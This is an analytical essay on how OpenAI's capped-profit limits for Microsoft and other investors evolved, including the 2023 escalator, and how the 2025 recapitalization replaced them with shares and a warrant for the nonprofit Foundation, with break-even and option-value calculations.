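Microsoft's lower caps would have started to matter earlier. If its $10 billion had bought ordinary shares at OpenAI's reported January 2023 valuation of $29 billion, the investment would have grown sixfold once the company was worth $174 billion. At $500 billion it would have grown about seventeenfold, or nearly sevenfold if dilution had reduced Microsoft's stake by 60%. This comparison is rough because Microsoft was also paying for a license to OpenAI's technology and did not buy at a simple share price. Still, it suggests that the cap Microsoft accepted in 2023 could have cost it a great deal within three years.

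Still, Microsoft had reason to think the bargain fair. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo remarked in court that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that the figure could as easily have been zero or negative. Sutskever had also cited the risk of loss as the reason for the high cap on the first round. An investor who expects most such investments to fail needs a large payoff from the few that succeed, and a cap reduces that payoff.

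Hood's email is consistent with the later valuations. She judged the cap by what an investor could reasonably hope for in 2019, and by that standard it was high. OpenAI had designed it for an outcome that few investors were counting on, and within six years the company's valuation had come close enough to that outcome for the caps to matter.

One investor reaching its cap would not immediately have helped the nonprofit. If the first-round investors had received their full 100 times their investment before Microsoft and the employees were paid in full, almost all of the next dollar would have gone to Microsoft and the employees. The nonprofit needed the company to pay every capped claim, and under the 2023 agreement those claims were due to grow by 20% a year from 2025.

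## How the caps changed before 2025

Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI capped each new round of investors at a lower multiple than the round before, as it had said it expected to. In January 2023, it gave Microsoft a cap that would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A judge's order and trial testimony now confirm Microsoft's terms, but most public information about other investors' caps still comes from press reports.

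### Lower multiples for new money

In 2021 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Altman for the podcast episode *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. Klein said he believed OpenAI capped returns at 100 times the investment. Altman replied that the cap had started there but had "come down every time we've raised more money" and was in the "single digits now".

Court records support his account. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's lawsuit, described Microsoft's terms in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Those terms match the figures from Musk's lawyers, so the cap on returns for new investments had fallen from 100 times the amount invested in the first round to 20 times in July 2019 and six times in March 2021. The evidence is strong because the judge cited exhibits for each deal and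 treated these facts as undisputed.

A new funding round did not lower the caps on older stakes, though a listener could have thought it did because Altman and Klein both spoke of a single cap. The first investors kept their cap of 100 times their investment, and Microsoft kept its cap of 20 times on its first $1 billion. The most that Microsoft could collect rose from $20 billion to $32 billion while the multiple on new money fell.

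The date when OpenAI set the total cap for all investors and employees is less clear. A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf put the company's overall cap "north of $250 billion", and the judge gives that figure in her account of 2019. If OpenAI set the total that early, most of it must have been meant for employees and future investors, since first-round investors and Microsoft could together claim only about $30 billion. The witness may instead have been describing the caps after the January 2023 agreement, since Kahn's and Schizer's totals for that date are close to that figure.

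### The January 2023 agreement

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that investors' caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The judge's order confirms this for Microsoft's largest investment. In return for $10 billion, Microsoft received the right to redeem "up to $60 billion initially, increasing by 20 percent annually" from January 2025.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, included the same term in a January 2023 board memo, which Nadella confirmed in court. GeekWire reported that a footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* calls this increase an "escalator". Bloomberg described the memo's $92 billion as a target and GeekWire described it as a projection, but it was also the most Microsoft could have received before the annual increases began.

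OpenAI did not abolish the caps until October 2025. Some accounts say that the 2023 deal removed them, but under the terms in the judge's order, there was still a maximum that Microsoft could receive on any given date. Musk used the claim that the deal removed the caps to argue that he had sued in time, and the jury never ruled on whether it was true, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

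The agreement did loosen the caps, though. The starting multiple stayed at six instead of falling again, even though ChatGPT had just become a huge success. With the yearly increases, the multiple on the 2023 money would have passed 20 in January 2031 and 100 in January 2040. Musk's description was wrong in 2023, but it would have become more accurate each year as the cap rose.

### Whose caps grew

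The order mentions the 20% growth only in connection with the $60 billion ceiling on Microsoft's 2023 investment. Smith's footnote seems to cover more. According to GeekWire, the increase could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. Four increases of 20% would multiply the whole $92 billion by 2.07, to $191 billion. If only the $60 billion grew, Microsoft's total would reach $156 billion, a rise of only 70%. The Economist reported a still broader rule change that would raise the first-round investors' cap of 100 times their investment.

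If the growth applied only to the 2023 investment, OpenAI never raised an existing cap. It sold a new claim on generous terms, so one more investor would be paid before the nonprofit received the residual. If the growth also covered older stakes, OpenAI gave earlier investors more than they had accepted. By The Economist's account, the cap of 100 times would have passed 1,000 times, as critics had feared in 2019, with the thirteenth increase in January 2037.

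The order is the best evidence for the 2023 investment, because the judge was describing the agreement itself. The memo and The Economist's report make wider growth plausible for older stakes but don't prove it. The order also records that Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, but doesn't give a cap for that money.

### How 20% a year compounds

The table shows how large the ceilings would have become under each version if the company had paid nothing out and no new investors had joined. The first two dollar columns show Microsoft's total ceiling. The last shows the combined ceiling for all capped claims, starting from Schizer's $275 billion.

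| Yearly increases | Microsoft's total, if only its 2023 ceiling grows | Microsoft's total, if all its ceilings grow | All capped claims, if every one grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $92 billion | $275 billion |
| 1 (January 2025) | $104 billion | $110 billion | $330 billion |
| 4 (January 2028) | $156 billion | $191 billion | $570 billion |
| 10 (January 2034) | $404 billion | $570 billion | $1.7 trillion |
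| 20 (January 2044) | $2.3 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

These figures assume that the increases compound. If each increase were 20% of the original amount, Microsoft's $92 billion would reach only $276 billion after ten increases. The memo's "roughly double" fits compounding slightly better, since four increases without compounding would add only 80%.

Most of this growth never happened, because OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025, after one increase at most. The term still affected what the nonprofit could expect, because it would receive the residual only after the company had paid these growing claims.

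Whether OpenAI could ever have paid the caps in full depends partly on how the contract treated money Microsoft had already received. One possibility is that the increase applied only to the unpaid balance, like interest on a loan. In that case, if all of Microsoft's caps grew, the first increase would add $18.4 billion to its $92 billion total. Payments of $15 billion a year would be smaller than that, so the balance would keep growing. At $20 billion a year, Microsoft would reach its cap in the fourteenth year, after collecting $277 billion. Without the growth, it would do so in the fifth year.

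Alternatively, the increase may have applied to the lifetime maximum, including sums already paid. The maximum would then rise by $18.4 billion in the first year and $38 billion in the fifth, regardless of what Microsoft had received. Equal yearly payments would have to be about $46 billion from the start to reach the maximum. If they had not reached it by the sixth increase, they never would, because each later increase would be larger than the yearly payment.

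Microsoft was due 49% of the company's distributions after recovering its investment. At that share, the company would have had to distribute about $38 billion, nearly twice its 2025 revenue, to pay Microsoft $18.4 billion.

However, payments that grow by more than 20% a year for long enough will eventually overtake a cap that grows by 20%. OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion in 2023, according to GeekWire, and grew about tenfold over the next two years. But a company growing that fast usually spends its income on further growth, and the caps would have risen during the years without payouts. If the first payout had come after the tenth increase, Microsoft would have needed $114 billion a year just to keep its unpaid balance from rising.

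The growth could also give investors a reason to wait for payment. An investor gains by being paid sooner if the cap is fixed, but if it rises 20% a year, an investor who is confident of being paid eventually may prefer that the company keep its money. Microsoft could veto payouts, so its preference could have mattered a great deal.

### What OpenAI told the public

Until 2023, the multiples moved in the direction OpenAI had described in its 2019 announcement. Altman's remark to Klein added some information, but listeners could not have linked it to a particular deal because Microsoft's 2021 investment was still secret.

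In March 2019, Altman sent Musk, a founder of OpenAI and a major donor, a draft of the announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap.

The public learned from the press that the cap could grow 20% a year. Altman testified to the Senate about "binding legal commitments" four months after the Microsoft agreement. His testimony was true, but senators could not have inferred from it that the cap on the largest known investment could grow almost fortyfold in twenty years. When TIME asked why the public should trust a for-profit company like OpenAI, Altman answered that it was not a for-profit company but a nonprofit with "a capped profit subsidiary".

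More than a year after the Microsoft agreement, Wired's *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for ‘Flagrant Breaches’ of Contract* still used the original figure, reporting that investors could get back 100 times their investment and that anything beyond this went to the nonprofit. A multiple of 100 was far above the cap on Microsoft's $10 billion in 2024, and it would have been below the cap after 2040.

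Private companies rarely publish their contracts with investors, and Microsoft had wanted to keep even its 2019 cap private. But OpenAI was asking the public to trust it partly because of the caps. It could have disclosed that some of them would grow and kept the rest of the agreement private.

### Whether the growth was justified

An investor has good reason to object to a fixed cap if the payout may be many years away, and OpenAI could not say when it would have profits to distribute. Turning $10 billion into $60 billion in five years is a return of about 43% a year. Over ten years the same gain is about 20% a year, and over twenty only 9%, which is modest for an investment that could easily have become worthless.

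OpenAI also needed much more money. Microsoft's 2023 investment was five times as large as its 2021 investment, and OpenAI had very little revenue when the two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that year that the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire's account of her deposition, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's executives said OpenAI had to reach that figure to justify the next investment. Nadella testified that the commitment was a "one-way door" for Microsoft too, because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

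These are good reasons to offer Microsoft something for the delay, but raising the cap by 20% a year was far more than compensation for waiting. If Microsoft had received the full amount on its 2023 investment after ten years, the cap's growth would have raised its maximum return from 20% a year to about 41%, or from 9% to about 30% if it had received the full amount after twenty years. Microsoft also had its own reasons to want the deal. Nadella wrote in an internal email in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. This suggests that OpenAI might have been able to get better terms, though the public record does not show what else the two sides considered.

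Altman had made a strong argument against a growing cap when he spoke to Klein. He said that OpenAI had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better", and that the cap avoided the worst of it. Under a fixed cap, further profit is worthless to an investor who has received the maximum. If the cap keeps rising, investors may never reach that point. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that Musk told the court OpenAI was "really a for-profit" with a "super high" cap. Musk runs a competitor and was suing OpenAI, but his objection follows from Altman's reasoning.

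Altman also told Klein that OpenAI had already worked out how public ownership would work past certain return thresholds. "The ink is dry on that," he said. Within two years OpenAI had agreed to a threshold that would rise every January, increasing the amount it would have to pay investors before the nonprofit received the residual. The nonprofit was still entitled to everything above the caps, so OpenAI could repeat its 2019 promise almost word for word.

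How much this mattered depended on how quickly OpenAI became extremely profitable. Altman thought a company with a powerful AI would find its cap "somewhat trivial to hit". If OpenAI had begun distributing trillions of dollars around 2030, it could have passed even a growing cap, and the nonprofit would have lost a fairly small part of an enormous residual. If the profits had arrived over several decades, the nonprofit might have received almost nothing beyond its own small capped claim.

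A lower rate would have protected the nonprofit much better while still paying Microsoft something for waiting. At 5% a year, the $60 billion ceiling would have reached about $98 billion after ten increases, compared with $372 billion at 20%. OpenAI could also have stopped the increases after a fixed number of years, but the judge mentioned no end date when describing the agreement.

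## How the 2025 conversion replaced caps with shares

On 27 December 2024, a few days before the cap on Microsoft's largest investment was due to start growing, OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace capped profit rights with ordinary shares. It kept that plan over the next ten months, but its plans for the nonprofit changed a good deal. In December it planned for the nonprofit to give up control of the company, but by May it had changed the plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control.

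### The plan for a separate charity

The December plan, called "Project Watershed" inside OpenAI according to GeekWire, would turn the company into a PBC that ran and controlled the business. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would exchange its old interest for shares in the PBC, at what OpenAI called "a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors".

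OpenAI mentioned the caps only when recounting its history and did not say explicitly that they would end. But ordinary shares have no maximum value, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that any limit on investors' returns was likely to change. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported his worry that a well-funded charity alongside the PBC would give the company too much freedom to become a "normal company".

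In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then trying to raise money.

On 10 February, Marc Toberoff (2025), a lawyer acting for Musk's company X.AI and several investment firms, sent the nonprofit's board a $97.4 billion offer for all of its assets. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. A rival's offer is weak evidence of a fair price, and this one would have bought control of OpenAI as well as a share of its profits. Still, it was more than three times the reported value of the nonprofit's stake, and a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations cited it when it petitioned California's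 attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April.

### Control stays, but the caps go

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the decision to civic leaders and to its talks with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had begun reviewing the plan in October 2024. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the decision but said it would have looked principled if OpenAI had made it in December, before the public pressure.

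In a letter to employees published the same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". This meant ending the caps, though he did not say so directly. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, later complained that the press and the public had treated the May decision as a huge win for OpenAI's opponents, even though the final plan gave OpenAI most of what it had originally wanted (Obsolete).

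On 11 September OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum and gave themselves 45 days to finalize the terms. The same day, the chair of OpenAI's board announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, but did not give a percentage (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The advocacy group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI as a whole had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

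### Who could stop the deal

The conversion could not go ahead without Microsoft's consent. Since 2019, Microsoft had held approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure as well as payouts. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights applied to the recapitalization, but stressed that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board.

Newer investors had set deadlines. A financing led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025, according to GeekWire. Investors in OpenAI's last two rounds could also reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the company did not free itself from the nonprofit's control in time (Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*). The exact terms are not public, but OpenAI confirmed in a 15 May letter to Bonta that the money it had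 raised was "conditioned on near-term structure changes" (OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)).

The May decision did not meet the reported condition, because it left the nonprofit in control. Lovely predicted that investors would waive their right to reclaim the money in return for the end of the caps. He counted the prediction as correct in October, when SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The approval is consistent with such a trade but does not prove it, because nobody has published what each investor agreed to.

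The deadlines also gave Microsoft more power, because each month it withheld consent brought OpenAI closer to losing the SoftBank money. They weakened the nonprofit too. Its directors had to approve the exchange and could in principle have refused, but refusing might have cost the company tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI had accepted those terms while its nonprofit was in control.

The two attorneys general could have gone to court. OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lovely cites. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. In the agreement that Bonta's office signed on 27 October, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in the state.

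### The terms at closing

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, two days after the 45-day period ended. The values below assume the company was worth $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus the warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

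OpenAI writes that all of these holders now own the same type of traditional stock, which rises in value proportionally for everyone. This is true of their financial stakes, but the Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N.

Microsoft's share was 32.5% in the September memorandum and fell to 27% when the SoftBank round diluted it. Microsoft also kept the right to use OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, as Fortune reported. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider. Because the deal included these other terms, Microsoft's percentage doesn't measure the value of its capped claims alone.

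### What the warrant promises

OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". It adds that the Foundation will receive more equity the further the share price exceeds a set price at the 15-year expiration.

Under this wording, the outcome depends on the share price at the end of the period. If the shares reached twelve times their starting price in the eighth year but fell back to nine times by the fifteenth, the Foundation would receive nothing. Not For Private Gain describes the trigger as a tenfold rise *within* 15 years, and under that description the Foundation would have qualified in the eighth year. On the day of the closing, Taylor wrote that the Foundation would gain ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", which does not settle which reading is correct.

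A rise in the share price is also harder to achieve than the same rise in the company's valuation if the company issues new shares. With no new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth $5 trillion. With 50% more shares, the company would have to be worth $7.5 trillion. In either case, a tenfold rise over 15 years would require the share price to grow by about 16.6% a year.

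OpenAI has not published the number of shares, the set price or the formula that connects them. It is also unclear whether the Foundation would have to pay for the shares. Companies often let the holder of a warrant take fewer shares instead of paying cash, and that would fit OpenAI's description. For example, a warrant for 10 million shares at $100 each would be worth $250 million if the share price were $125 at expiration, and the company could settle it with 2 million shares. At a share price of $200, the warrant would be worth $1 billion, or 5 million shares.

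If the warrant works this way and its set price is ten times the starting price, the warrant would be worth almost nothing just above the trigger. But The Information, citing a person involved in the talks, reported that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. These can't both be right, so either the set price is well below the trigger, the Foundation receives a large block of shares as soon as the share price passes the trigger, or The Information's source was mistaken.

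Neither the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) nor the Delaware Attorney General's press release on that state's review mentions the warrant or the 26%. *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), by the financial data company PitchBook, notes that investors cannot work out how much the warrant might dilute their stakes while the number of shares is secret. The only public hint of the warrant's worth came in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's rights to OpenAI shares had been valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

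### How the 26% was set

OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that the nonprofit's charitable assets were principally its "capped and residual equity stakes" in the company. It argued that nobody had diverted those assets, since the nonprofit still held them and would exchange them for shares. By that account, the old profit rights were charitable property, so the shares had to be worth about as much as the rights the nonprofit was giving up.

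Court filings revealed some of the valuations behind the deal. Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth between $122 billion and $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, which advised OpenAI, estimated $353 billion.

The gap mattered because the old claims were for fixed maximum sums. A claim worth $50 billion is a third of a company worth $150 billion, but a seventh of one worth $350 billion. A low valuation therefore favored investors with capped claims over the nonprofit, which owned whatever was left. Morgan Stanley's entire range was below Schizer's total of $275 billion for the capped claims, while Goldman Sachs's figure was above it. In a deposition, Altman called the $500 billion valuation implied by the final deal the "willing buyer-willing seller market price" and said he wouldn't argue with it.

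These figures are values for the whole company, so they don't explain the Foundation's 26% stake. Dividing the company also required estimating how likely OpenAI was to earn enough to pay the capped returns in full, and when. OpenAI has not published such an estimate. It says only that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's directors, who approved the terms unanimously.

The nonprofit's stake grew in value during the negotiations, but how much of the growth came from better terms depends on which company valuation the $30 billion figure reported in January was based on. A 26% stake would have been worth about $41 billion when the company was valued at $157 billion, and about $88 billion at $340 billion. The rest of the increase to $130 billion came from the company's rising valuation. The nonprofit may also have held a larger percentage before the SoftBank round, about 31%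 if that round diluted it in the same proportion as Microsoft.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, and one of her three aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. Her office did not announce a valuation. In California, Bonta agreed not to object partly "in reliance on" OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta had his own advisers, but the memorandum records OpenAI's assurance and no finding by the state about the price.

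Two public officials examined the exchange and let it proceed, and at least one of them had a bank check it. Their review is better evidence of fairness than OpenAI's word alone, but outsiders cannot verify it because nobody has released the analysis.

### OpenAI's reasons for dropping the caps

Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good ones. This matches his 2019 worry that one group of investors could capture almost all future value.

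Lovely answered that if competition had made enormous profits impossible, the caps would never take effect and investors would have no reason to fight them. Their pressure to remove the caps suggested they still expected such profits. He doubted that investors disliked the complexity of OpenAI's structure more than the caps.

His argument is strong against caps of 100 times the investment but weaker against the lower caps that OpenAI gave later investors. Microsoft's cap of six times its investment could have cost it money at valuations OpenAI had already reached. Even if competition makes very large profits less likely, it can also make investors less willing to accept a cap, because they can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI instead. That is a good reason to offer *new* investors better terms, but not to release Microsoft and the first-round investors, who had already put in their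 money and agreed to a maximum. OpenAI most likely released Microsoft because it needed Microsoft's signature.

OpenAI also argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. In the December plan, it wrote that investors needed "conventional equity" at the scale it now required. It told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because it could not offer them traditional shares, while Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. OpenAI did not name these investors, and it was writing to a regulator whose consent it needed.

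Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". That was the 2019 multiple, which no longer applied to new money. Lovely thought it far from clear that OpenAI needed the restructuring to keep growing. OpenAI had raised very large sums under the caps, but investors had put in much of the latest money on the understanding that the structure would change, so those rounds don't show that investors would have accepted the caps permanently.

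When the conversion closed, Taylor gave another reason for it, saying that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old order of payment, the nonprofit might have waited decades for the residual or received nothing. A charity that wants to prepare society for AGI may reasonably prefer a smaller sum it can use in time. This is a better argument for exchanging part of the residual than for giving up all of it, and it depends on the Foundation turning its shares into money before AGI arrives.

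### Objections to the price and to the board

Not For Private Gain, the group of former OpenAI employees and lawyers behind the open letters to the attorneys general, argued in April 2025 that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. OpenAI eventually responded by leaving the nonprofit in control. By November the group considered the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan, largely because of the safety powers the attorneys general had secured.

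Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and the warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, calculated from the projections OpenAI had given investors. It thought this unlikely, and said the exchange would otherwise be "a loss for the public". The group could not do the calculation because OpenAI had not disclosed the economics of the warrant or the details of the latest caps. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was calling the restructuring "a major loss for the public" without attaching that condition.

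The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that he thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. He valued control alone at 20% to 40% of the company. But the Foundation still appoints the company's directors, so that part of his estimate should count only to the extent that the Foundation's control has weakened.

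OpenAI answers complaints about the price by saying that the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did when the deal closed, so the claim depends on the warrant paying out or on Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the Foundation's. Lovely accepted that the warrant was better than nothing, but he judged the deal dramatically worse for the nonprofit than the caps if OpenAI does extremely well, which is the situation the caps were designed for.

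Not For Private Gain also warned that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution. OpenAI presents the same link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's growth as an advantage. If only the price after 15 years counts, the warrant gives the Foundation little reason to rush any particular product. But the Foundation still has a reason to want a very large company by 2040, since it gains nothing from the warrant if the company grows eightfold.

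The OpenAI Files, a project of the watchdog groups The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, questioned whether the directors who approved the exchange were independent. It documented potential conflicts of interest for Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, whose businesses were customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. OpenAI lists all three as independent directors, and told Bonta that its board was "majority independent" and had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy after November 2023. The unanimous vote is less reassuring if three of the directors had business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Such a director might care more about closing the deal on time than about getting the Foundation a slightly larger stake, even without wanting the nonprofit to do badly.

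The Midas Project wrote that OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history", because it had voluntarily transferred so much of the public's entitlement to private investors. OpenAI wrote that the exchange could make the nonprofit the best-resourced charitable organization ever. Both statements can be true, because a charity can become extremely rich by giving up a claim that was worth even more.

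## What the nonprofit gave up compared with what it received

The nonprofit's old residual claim and the shares that replaced it pay off in different circumstances, so whether the exchange was a good one depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. A short calculation shows the point at which one becomes worth more than the other.

### The break-even point

Let V be all the money the company ever pays out, and C the sum of the capped claims. Under the old terms, the residual was V − C, or zero if V was smaller than C. Under the new terms, the Foundation's shares bring it 26% of every dollar, or 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives:

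V = C / (1 − 0.26)

The shares are worth more if V is below this level, and the residual is worth more if V is above it.

The two ceilings in the documents Fortune saw in January 2023 add up to $242 billion. If C is that sum, the break-even point is about $327 billion, where the residual and the shares would each bring in about $85 billion. If the company paid out only $100 billion, the residual would be zero and the shares would bring in $26 billion. At $1 trillion, the residual would be $758 billion and the shares $260 billion.

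The next table adds the 20% yearly growth, assuming that it applies to every capped claim and that the company pays nothing out in the meantime.

| Growth before payment | C | Break-even V | Residual if V is $5 trillion | Shares if V is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $242 billion | $327 billion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 10 years | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
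| 20 years | $9.3 trillion | $12.5 trillion | $0 | $1.3 trillion |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The zero in the last row depends on every ceiling growing, but the court record confirms growth only for the $60 billion ceiling on Microsoft's 2023 investment. If only that ceiling grew, C would reach about $2.5 trillion after 20 years. The residual at $5 trillion would then be $2.5 trillion, almost twice what the shares would pay.

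The $242 billion is also a minimum, because it leaves out investors who arrived after January 2023, and perhaps the first-round investors and some employees. Schizer's total of $275 billion, which includes about $6 billion for the nonprofit itself, would raise the break-even point only to about $363 billion. Later investors could raise it much more. A single $40 billion investment, capped at six times the amount invested, would add $240 billion to C and nearly double the break-even point.

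Some later investors may not have had capped returns. Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently". Uncapped investors would keep receiving a share of payouts indefinitely, so V − C would overstate the old residual. If they were entitled to a tenth of all payouts, the residual at $5 trillion would fall from $4.8 trillion to about $4.3 trillion, still far more than the shares would pay.

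Microsoft's position is nearly the opposite of the nonprofit's. In *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), a Money Stuff column, Bloomberg's Matt Levine calculated Microsoft's share of OpenAI's lifetime profits under the old order of payment. Microsoft would have received 60% of the first $1 billion and 73.5% of the first $10 billion. If the total reached $1 trillion, it would have received less than 14%, even with Levine's guess of a $137.5 billion cap, well above the actual $92 billion.

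Microsoft's 27% of the shares would bring it more than its old $92 billion cap once V passes about $341 billion. At $5 trillion, it would receive $1.35 trillion, almost fifteen times its former maximum. But if V were $100 billion, it would receive $27 billion, compared with about $53 billion under the old terms.

### The old claim as a call option

A *call option* is a right to buy something at a fixed price. On the day it expires, the right to buy a house for $242,000 is worth nothing if the house would sell for $200,000, and $58,000 if it would sell for $300,000. The residual worked the same way, with V as the house's value and C as the fixed price. It paid nothing in ordinary success and nearly all of the value in extreme success, whereas shares pay in proportion to the company's value at every level.

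"Ordinary" here includes results that would count as a success at almost any other company. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit's residual would still be zero, while the shares would bring the Foundation $52 billion.

An option is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, even if the average outcome stays the same. If the company is certain to pay out $300 billion, the residual is worth $58 billion and the shares are worth $78 billion. Now suppose it has a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $2.1 trillion. The average payout is still $300 billion, and the shares still average $78 billion, but the residual averages $186 billion, all of it from the unlikely outcome.

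This is why the company's valuation alone cannot show whether the exchange was fair. A valuation is roughly the average of what investors think the company's possible futures are worth today, and the residual depended on how widely those futures varied. Levine applied the order of payment to OpenAI's $157 billion valuation as if it were the company's lifetime profit, which he called a crude approximation. The same method applied to the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion gives a residual of $258 billion, about twice the $130 billion in shares that the Foundation received.

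Uncertainty about OpenAI's future would raise the residual's value above $258 billion, while growth in the capped claims would reduce it. At a $500 billion valuation, the shares are worth more than the residual if C exceeds $370 billion. Growing at 20% a year, C would rise from $242 billion to that level in less than two and a half years. At today's valuations, then, whether the shares or the old claim is worth more depends heavily on contract details that OpenAI has not published. If V reaches many trillions of dollars within about ten years, the old claim is worth far more.

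### How much the warrant restores

Like the residual, the warrant is an option, so if OpenAI is extremely successful, the warrant gives back some of what the nonprofit lost. If its exercise price is ten times the share price at the recapitalization, it starts to pay when the company is worth about $5 trillion, assuming no new shares are issued. The residual would have started to pay at a company value of $242 billion if the caps had not grown, or $1.5 trillion if they had grown for ten years.

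The warrant also pays the nonprofit a smaller part of each extra dollar than its old claim did. Once the company had met the capped claims, the nonprofit was due every extra dollar in full. Its shares now bring it 26 cents of each, and a warrant for 10% of the company would add 10 cents above the set price. To match the old claim at that level, the warrant would have to cover 74% of the company.

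The next table assumes a warrant over 10% of the company with a set price equivalent to $5 trillion. For simplicity, it also assumes the company is worth V when the warrant expires in 2040. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| V | Shares alone | Shares and warrant | Residual, no growth in caps | Residual, 10 years' growth | Residual, 20 years' growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
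| 10 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 29.8 | 28.5 | 20.7 |

The Information's source described a more generous warrant, worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. A $500 billion payout at that valuation would cover about a seventh of the gap between the Foundation's shares and the residual if the caps had not grown, and less than a quarter of the gap if they had grown for ten years. If all the caps had grown for 20 years, there would be no gap, and the entire payout would be a gain for the Foundation.

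According to Slashdot, the Foundation's tax return lists $26.8 billion in share rights. If those rights are the warrant, a standard option-pricing formula can give a rough estimate of the warrant's size from that value.

The result depends on how much OpenAI's share price is likely to swing. If the set price is ten times the starting price and the interest rate is 4.5%, a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover about 10% of the company if the share price typically moves by 60% a year, or about 23% if it typically moves by 40%. At a company value of $10 trillion, the smaller warrant would pay about $0.5 trillion and the larger one about $1.1 trillion. Both amounts are far below the residual with ten years' growth in the caps, but outsiders cannot rule out a larger payment while the number of shares and the formula are secret.

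### What the model leaves out

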